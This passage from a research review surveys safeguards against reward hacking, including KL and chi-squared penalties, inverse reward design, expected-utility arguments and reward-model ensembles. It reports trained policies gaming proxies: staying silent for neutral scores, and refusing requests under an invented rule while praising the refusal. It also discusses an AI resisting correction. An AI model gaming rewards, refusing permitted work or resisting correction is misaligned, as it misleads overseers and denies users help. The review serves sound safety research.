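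The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives shorter programs more weight. Any hypothesis that fits the data can be altered to predict the same behaviour until some unprecedented event, and reward-maximizing behaviour from then on. The altered program is only slightly longer if the event and the reward are simple to describe. Since the event has never occurred, no data can count against the altered hypothesis, so the imitator must keep giving it some weight. A system trained with a KL penalty can wait for the event, incur a one-off penalty that depends on the extra program length, and then pursue the reward in any way.

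More training data hardly helps. It makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, but so slowly that the safe KL budget barely grows.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a mild version of this in Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. It had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5 out of 1. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of the KL budget in the first few turns. After that, staying silent added little KL because the base model assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing. A separate language model chose the original Mixtral's transcripts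 over these 88.7% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that has about a one in 22,000 chance of occurring. The team doubts that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond this way, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the model of it. The experiment shows that a budget that looks small per token can allow a complete change of behaviour. However, it involved only a few training runs and did not test whether reward-maximizing policies are generally simple, which the theorem also requires.

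The proposed repair is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the system uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If one of the plausible hypotheses correctly describes the people being imitated, the imitator is never more likely than they are to take a given action. A KL limit relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the people themselves. But nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a realistic model, and a system held this close to human behaviour may also achieve much less than it otherwise could.

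### A stricter penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, keep the penalty but change what it measures. They define a reasonable proxy as one whose correlation r with U is positive across the situations and actions that γ produces. In one of their traffic simulations, V is the average speed of vehicles and U is the negative of total commuting time. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but V may be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere.

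Their penalty differs from the usual one in two ways. First, like Kosoy's version of quantilizing, it takes account of where the policy ends up. It compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action, where the usual penalty compares only their choices in each state. Second, it replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = the sum of π(s, a)² / γ(s, a), minus 1,

where π(s, a) and γ(s, a) are now the shares of time each policy spends taking action a in state s. Dividing by γ makes rare outcomes far more expensive than taking a logarithm does. A 0.1-quantilizer has a χ² of at most 9. A policy with a χ² budget of 9 could cause the one-in-a-million disaster about 0.3% of the time, compared with 20% under the matching KL budget and 0.001% for the quantilizer. In the heavy-tailed example above, the policy that cost 0.003 nats has a χ² of about ten billion.

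The guarantee follows from splitting V into two parts. Rescale U and V so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under γ. V is then r times U plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with U. Moving from γ to π can raise the average of that remainder by at most √χ², so

gain in U ≥ (gain in V − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

The system maximizes the part in brackets. The better the correlation, the smaller the penalty it needs.

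Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in RLHF. Penalties on the states visited gave a higher true reward than penalties on action choices in every environment. Chi-squared penalties were also less sensitive to their weight than KL penalties, and often gave a higher true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the guarantee. They work out the worst U that has correlation r with the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. On the same rescaled measures, this gives

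gain in U ≥ r × (gain in V) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in V)²).

For the β = 0.05 policy in the three-output example, the older bound guarantees an average U of at least 0.824. The newer bound guarantees at least 0.857, which is the policy's actual average. In five simulated environments, the newer method's worst-case results were better than the older method's, and its results varied less as the correlation changed.

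Both bounds depend on r, which designers can only estimate, because calculating it requires U. They also give no protection in states that γ never visits, because a correlation measured under γ carries no information about them. The newer theorem excludes policies that visit those states.

### Recent tests on language models

Two studies from 2026 tested KL penalties against current forms of reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained smaller language models to grade answers as a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, would. It then trained Llama-3.1-8B to get high grades from a 14-billion-parameter judge that gives a score without reasoning first, using KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At every weight, the policy showed the same kind of reward hacking as it did with no penalty, with grades from the smaller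 judge rising while those from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell.

When graders reasoned before scoring, the policy learned to refuse requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. The problem seemed solved until the team read these outputs, which gpt-oss-120b also scored highly. Experiments that use a strong model as U, including several described above, can therefore miss failures that a person would notice at once.

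Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had more success with KL, but found something better. They suggest that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of V, where a small change to the model's parameters would lose much of the reward. Their method penalizes the steepness of V with respect to those parameters, which steers training towards flatter regions. It places no limit on the distance from γ. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5 models:

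| Model size | Source of V | Measure of success | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Reward model | Win rate against reference answers | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| 1.5B | Language model judge | Accuracy on school maths | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5B | Language model judge | Accuracy on school maths | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.5B | Automatic answer check | Accuracy on school maths | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

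The KL penalty kept the 1.5B model from failing almost completely, so the Llama result doesn't show that KL penalties never work. But it held the 0.5B model back in the setting with an automatic check, where V was more accurate. The gradient penalty did best in all four rows, though these are small models. Its supporting theory also assumes continuous actions, which language models don't have. The gradient penalty could also favour a broad region where V is consistently wrong. Because it ignores γ, it can't offer the kind of guarantee that a quantilizer or a chi-squared penalty does.

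Published training recipes now differ on whether to include the KL term. Ackermann and colleagues report that recent work on tasks with checkable answers has generally dropped it, citing the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models. The Kimi team kept it in 2025 to stabilize training. Developers who drop it rely on their answer checks being accurate and want the model to move further from its starting point than a KL penalty would allow.

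## Treating the stated reward as uncertain evidence

Quantilizers and KL penalties take the proxy V as given and limit how hard or how far the system may pursue it. Another approach changes how the system interprets V. Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, so V is good evidence about the true objective U in those situations but may be no evidence in others.

### Inverse Reward Design

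Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a method in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward does not account for lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through the lava.

The method assumes that Alice is fairly good at her job. She tends to write a V that produces behaviour with high U in the environment she is designing for, which gives the likelihood

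P(V | U) ∝ exp(α × average U of the behaviour that V produces in the training environment).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α measures how reliable a designer she is. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's beliefs about U after it has seen V:

P(U | V) ∝ P(U) × exp(α × average U of that behaviour) / Z(U).

P(U) is the robot's initial belief about U. Z(U) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written. It prevents a candidate from gaining probability just because it assigns high reward to all behaviour.

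Two candidates for U might differ only in how they value lava. The training environment has no lava, so both assign the same value to the robot's behaviour there under any proxy. Alice's choice of V is therefore no evidence for one over the other. The robot has learned a good deal about grass and dirt, but it remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

Z(U) takes a lot of computation because each possible proxy requires solving a separate planning problem. The team approximated it by sampling proxies. They also tried treating V as if it were α demonstrations of good behaviour in the training environment, then inferring a reward from those demonstrations.

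### Why averaging is not enough

Maximizing the probability-weighted average of the candidate rewards ignores how far apart the candidates are, because that average is itself a fixed reward function. In this method every candidate is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain crossed, so the average is another weighted sum of the same features, with the average weights.

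Suppose a shortcut across one lava square saves 2 points of travel time, and the robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10 or +10. On average lava is worth 0, so the robot takes the shortcut, just as it would if it were certain that lava was harmless.

Averaging can still help if the errors lean one way. If lava is worth either −10 or 0, the average is −5 and the robot goes around it. In the three-output example, suppose the system assumes that either V or the real U is correct. It will return A instead of C if it gives the real U a probability above about 4%. The averaged reward is better than V here, but it is still fixed.

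The spread itself matters only if something else changes, such as the robot being able to learn more. If it could ask Alice about lava first, it would cross only if lava was worth +10, for an expected gain of 6 instead of 2, so it should be willing to give up as many as 4 points for the answer. The spread can also matter if returns diminish or the robot's decision rule is averse to risk.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose risk aversion. Their robot draws a sample of candidates from its beliefs and picks the plan that maximizes

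the lowest total reward that any sampled candidate gives the plan.

If lava could be worth −10 or +10, the shortcut's worst case is −8, so the robot goes around. A stricter version uses the worst candidate reward function at each step separately. It did better in preliminary tests, probably because no single sampled candidate has to give every terrain a low reward at once.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to the value of every action can change which action has the best worst case if the constant differs between candidate rewards. It makes no difference to a robot that maximizes an average. If one action is set to zero under every candidate, the robot will choose it over an alternative unless the alternative scores higher under every candidate. In the preliminary tests, the average behaviour in the training environment worked best as the reference.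 This brings the method close to a penalty for leaving trusted behaviour, since a robot that is unsure of everything falls back on what it would have done in training.

### The Lavaland experiment

The team tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. There were four versions:

| Version | What the robot observes | How a literal reading of V fails |
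|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | The weight on lava is arbitrary |
| Reward hacking | Three indicators from each of two sensors | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, with no lava indicator | A linear model fitted to 1,000 samples of safe terrain gives lava an arbitrary value |
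| Classifier | The output of a classifier for grass, dirt and target | The classifier may label lava as the target |

In the first two versions, the team picked V at random. In the others, V was meant to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The team measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

A robot that combined the inference with worst-case planning reliably avoided lava when it had terrain indicators, and did so much more often than a robot that took V literally. The results were similar with raw observations, even though neither Alice nor the robot had any concept of lava. The classifier version was much harder for every method, because the classifier had often labelled lava as a familiar terrain before the robot reasoned about it.

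Lavaland is a favourable test because it had so little lava that a safe path resembling those in training usually existed. The researchers also chose the rewards themselves or drew them at random, so the results don't show how well the method handles the mistakes real designers make. The robot also avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad. It would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava, so the team expected follow-up questions to the designer to be important.

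The method also depends on realizability, the assumption that the true reward function is among the hypotheses the agent considers. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what Alice wants, so the robot could not infer a good reward function.

### Armstrong's case for expected utility

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, has argued in a series of posts that an agent can keep maximizing expected utility, with no special rule for caution, if its designers put everything they know into the utility function, including what they know about their own uncertainty.

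His 2018 post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* gives an agent 1,000 units to spend on 1,005 variables. The agent knows that people care about five of them. It also knows that they care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which. Returns diminish roughly as a square root, so 200 units raise a variable to about 14. If all variables cost the same, the results under three definitions of V are approximately:

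| What V measures | Each of the five known variables | Each of the other 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five known variables | 14 | 0 |
| Expected average of all 105 that matter | 8 | 0.8 |
| Expected minimum of all 105 that matter | 1 | 1 |

All three agents maximize expected utility. The first neglects nearly everything people care about. The second hedges a little, but when Armstrong makes some variables take 40 times as much effort to raise, it leaves them barely above zero. The third spreads its effort because any neglected variable might be the one that sets the minimum. Once about 40 of the unknown variables are this hard to raise, at least one of them almost certainly matters, so the third agent raises those too.

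The third agent's caution comes from the assumption, which Armstrong calls the fragility of value, that losing any one thing important to humans is very bad. The example also supplies a complete list of what might matter, and every item on it is something people want more of or don't mind. Armstrong raised both problems himself, and agreed with a commenter that the model doesn't deal with adversaries.

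#### Learning how wrong the designers tend to be

*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) considers what happens when designers patch a reward after each failure. In its example, a robot crossing a grid loses 1 point per turn. After its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, the robot avoids the baby but smashes vases.

He proposed that the robot treat the baby as an example of things worth protecting. Suppose experience suggests that people value about one in six kinds of object, each worth a tenth as much as a baby, or 10 points. Each unknown object carries an expected penalty of 10/6, or about 1.7 points, and the best route takes nine turns and crushes two objects, for an expected score of −12.3. Simply averaging over the possible values helps here because the likely errors are all in the direction of harm.

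People also underestimate how much they have left out. In Armstrong's story, the designers first say that one object in twelve matters, then one in nine, then one in six, while the true figure is one in three. A robot that has seen them revise the figure upwards each time can move straight to one in three and risk crushing only one object. The general proposal gives the AI a best guess at U, encodes the known uncertainty about that guess, and lets the AI correct that uncertainty from people's later behaviour. Designers would repeat this for each type of uncertainty.

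This works for a single number with a visible trend, but it is much less clear that it works for kinds of mistakes nobody has thought of. Wei Dai asked how the AI would discover an error if the designers had wrongly given something a value of zero and expressed no doubt about it. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was aspirational.

Dai also worried that an AI whose uncertainty never goes away might waste enormous resources on things people turn out not to want, and might resist correction because correction would change its goals. Safety would then depend mostly on having a reliable way to shut it down. Armstrong agreed that some loss was likely but thought it might be worth accepting to avoid maximizing a wrong goal.

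#### Expecting harm as information

How much can an agent learn from the bare fact that maximizing a proxy tends to go wrong? Armstrong took this up in October 2019 in *All I know is Goodhart*. If the agent thinks V is as likely to underrate any policy as to overrate it by the same amount, the errors cancel and it maximizes V. But people who worry about Goodhart's law expect something more specific, namely that the V-maximizing policy will achieve less U than some default policy. In terms of the proxy error, V − U, this means that

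error of the V-maximizer − error of the default > V of the V-maximizer − V of the default.

The right side can't be negative, because the V-maximizer has the highest possible V. So if a pattern of errors satisfies the condition, its mirror image fails it. The errors then no longer cancel, and the agent maximizes V minus the expected error, which is generally a different goal. A more capable agent can raise V further above the default, which makes the condition stricter.

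The condition is limited because it concerns only two policies. A commenter pointed out that unless the agent knows how errors at different policies are related, it can switch to a third policy that exploits V in another way and scores nearly as high. Armstrong conceded, "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information".

#### When maximizing is the right choice

In December 2019 Armstrong argued that some apparent Goodhart failures aren't failures. In his example, a robot can stand on a left or a right square. It assigns a 50.1% probability to U giving a point for each turn on the left, and 49.9% to U giving a point for each turn on the right. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

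That looks like reckless devotion to a slightly more probable proxy. Yet someone who cared only about the right square, and didn't know in advance which side would come out as more probable, would accept the robot's rule, since moving back and forth wastes turns in between. If this result seems alarming as a model of AI, Armstrong argued, it must be because people know something about their values that the example leaves out. He gave four conditions under which there is no need to fear Goodhart effects unduly:

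- The agent averages over all the candidate rewards instead of adopting the most probable one.
- The right reward is among the candidates, and the agent doesn't mark it down for being complicated.
- The candidates are on comparable scales, so that one with huge or easily won rewards doesn't attract all the effort.
- If the right reward has diminishing returns, the candidates include them.

The last condition changes the robot's behaviour. If each extra turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the robot keeps returning to both squares. Armstrong thought the second condition was the hardest to ensure, and his critics concentrated on it.

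### Demski's reply

Abram Demski of MIRI once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional form of Goodhart's law. He withdrew the claim in June 2019 in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, where he asked why a weighted average of several approximately correct rewards would be safe to optimize hard if a single one is not. The average is itself only approximately correct, so although it may withstand more optimization before it fails, the difference is only one of degree.

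Maximizing expected utility is usually defended as the best anyone can do once they have quantified their uncertainty. Demski answered that this holds only if the probabilities are right, or at least if one of the hypotheses is true. This weaker condition, called realizability, is still a strong assumption, because the world is far more complicated than any set of hypotheses that an agent within it can hold. If it fails, an agent can update correctly by Bayes' rule and still overrate its chosen actions every time.

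He thought a better safeguard was calibration, in which an agent corrects any systematic gap between its estimates and the results. If actions with an estimated value of 0.99 keep turning out to be worth 0.5, the agent learns to lower its estimates for them. This corrects much of regressional Goodhart, but it doesn't help with extreme actions the agent has rarely or never tried, because there are few or no results to learn from.

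An agent that maximizes the average over candidates can choose a plan that is bad under the true U, even when the true U is among them. Suppose there are ten equally probable candidates. One plan is worth 1 under all ten. Another is worth 12 under nine of them and −90 under the tenth, which is the true one. The second plan has the higher average, 1.8, so the agent chooses it. Demski noted that no candidate with a probability below one half is guaranteed any consideration. A candidate's probability sets the rate at which the agent trades it off against the others, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the resources.

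One commenter expected a well-calibrated agent to notice such disagreement and ask a person. Demski agreed that this would work for a while. But asking has drawbacks, and eventually the agent will have learned what it can and will optimize hard over the remaining candidates. The plans with the highest average scores are then likely to be unfamiliar ones, because these greatly outnumber familiar plans and the candidates disagree most about them. He suspected that a full answer would include some randomizing, as in quantilizers, with more optimization allowed as the agent becomes more certain about U.

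Armstrong replied that the sacrifice problem assumes U is roughly linear in resources. If value is fragile, losing something essential means a loss of far more than 90. If the loss is 1,000, the second plan averages −89.2 and the agent rejects it. On realizability, he hoped to define human preferences as the output of a specified process for constructing them, so that a large enough set would contain the right answer by definition.

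By the end of the exchange, both thought that more information about human values reduces Goodhart effects, but neither was sure it could eliminate them. Demski still preferred methods that work when none of the hypotheses is true, partly because people may not have an exact utility function to find. He was also reluctant to rely on assumptions about resources. He hoped instead to show that candidate utility functions learned from the same human data would overlap enough that an agent could seldom satisfy most of them while doing very badly on one, though nobody in the discussion proved this.

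A 2023 project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, took a position between them. Its *AISC team report* shows that if an expected-utility maximizer has ideal beliefs, the plan it chooses is worth, on average, what it expects. For instance, if some scores are much noisier than others, such an agent treats an extremely high score as a sign of noise and picks a plan with a more moderate one. But a real agent has only an estimate of the ideal beliefs. That estimate is itself a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it when the agent maximizes expected utility under it. Adding beliefs about the quality of those beliefs only moves the problem to the added beliefs.

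### The average against the worst case

Worst-case planning would have avoided the sacrifice in the ten-candidate example, since the second plan's minimum is −90. Armstrong argued against worst-case planning in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). Suppose exactly one of a trillion trillion variables is essential and nobody knows which. A worst-case planner refuses to risk any of them, whatever it could gain. If one is already lost, the planner will give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it. An agent that maximizes the average instead weighs each risk by its probability.

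He argues more broadly that if a worst-case rule works better than an average, there must be a reason, and designers who know that reason can build it into the utility functions being averaged. They would then get the same protection and could still trade it off against other goods. Rough probabilities would be enough, because errors in them only rescale parts of the goal. Goodhart's law would still apply if the designers left out a variable or treated an essential one as merely desirable.

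This is persuasive when the designers can state the reason, but a worst-case rule is most attractive when they can't. Armstrong allowed that such a rule might be safer in practice if people are bad at writing down their own trade-offs. The rule also requires less of the hypotheses. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* observed that the true U need not be among them, as long as some candidate rules out every action that U would rule out. One such candidate can be enough to stop a worst-case planner, whereas in an average the other candidates can outweigh it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the same rule to uncertainty about the world. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic idealized agent, which sometimes defers to a mentor, will probably never cause an unprecedented event itself, provided that the true environment is among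 its hypotheses.

### Reward-model ensembles

Language-model developers can approximate uncertainty about U by training several reward models and looking at where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried scoring each answer by the models' average, by their minimum, and by the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula,

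cautious score = −β × ln(average of exp(−V/β) over the models),

where β can be the same number that sets the price of KL divergence. If eight models score an answer 1 and two score it 0, the cautious score is 0.70 at β = 1 and 0.16 at β = 0.1. It approaches the average of 0.8 as β grows and the minimum of 0 as β shrinks.

The formula is useful only to the extent that disagreement among the models reflects their error. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%. The models also make some of the same mistakes, which is why *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews evidence that models pretrained separately do better than models that differ only in fine-tuning, but still share some failures. It also cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which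 an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. If every model overrates output C, their scores will agree, and even the minimum will be too high.
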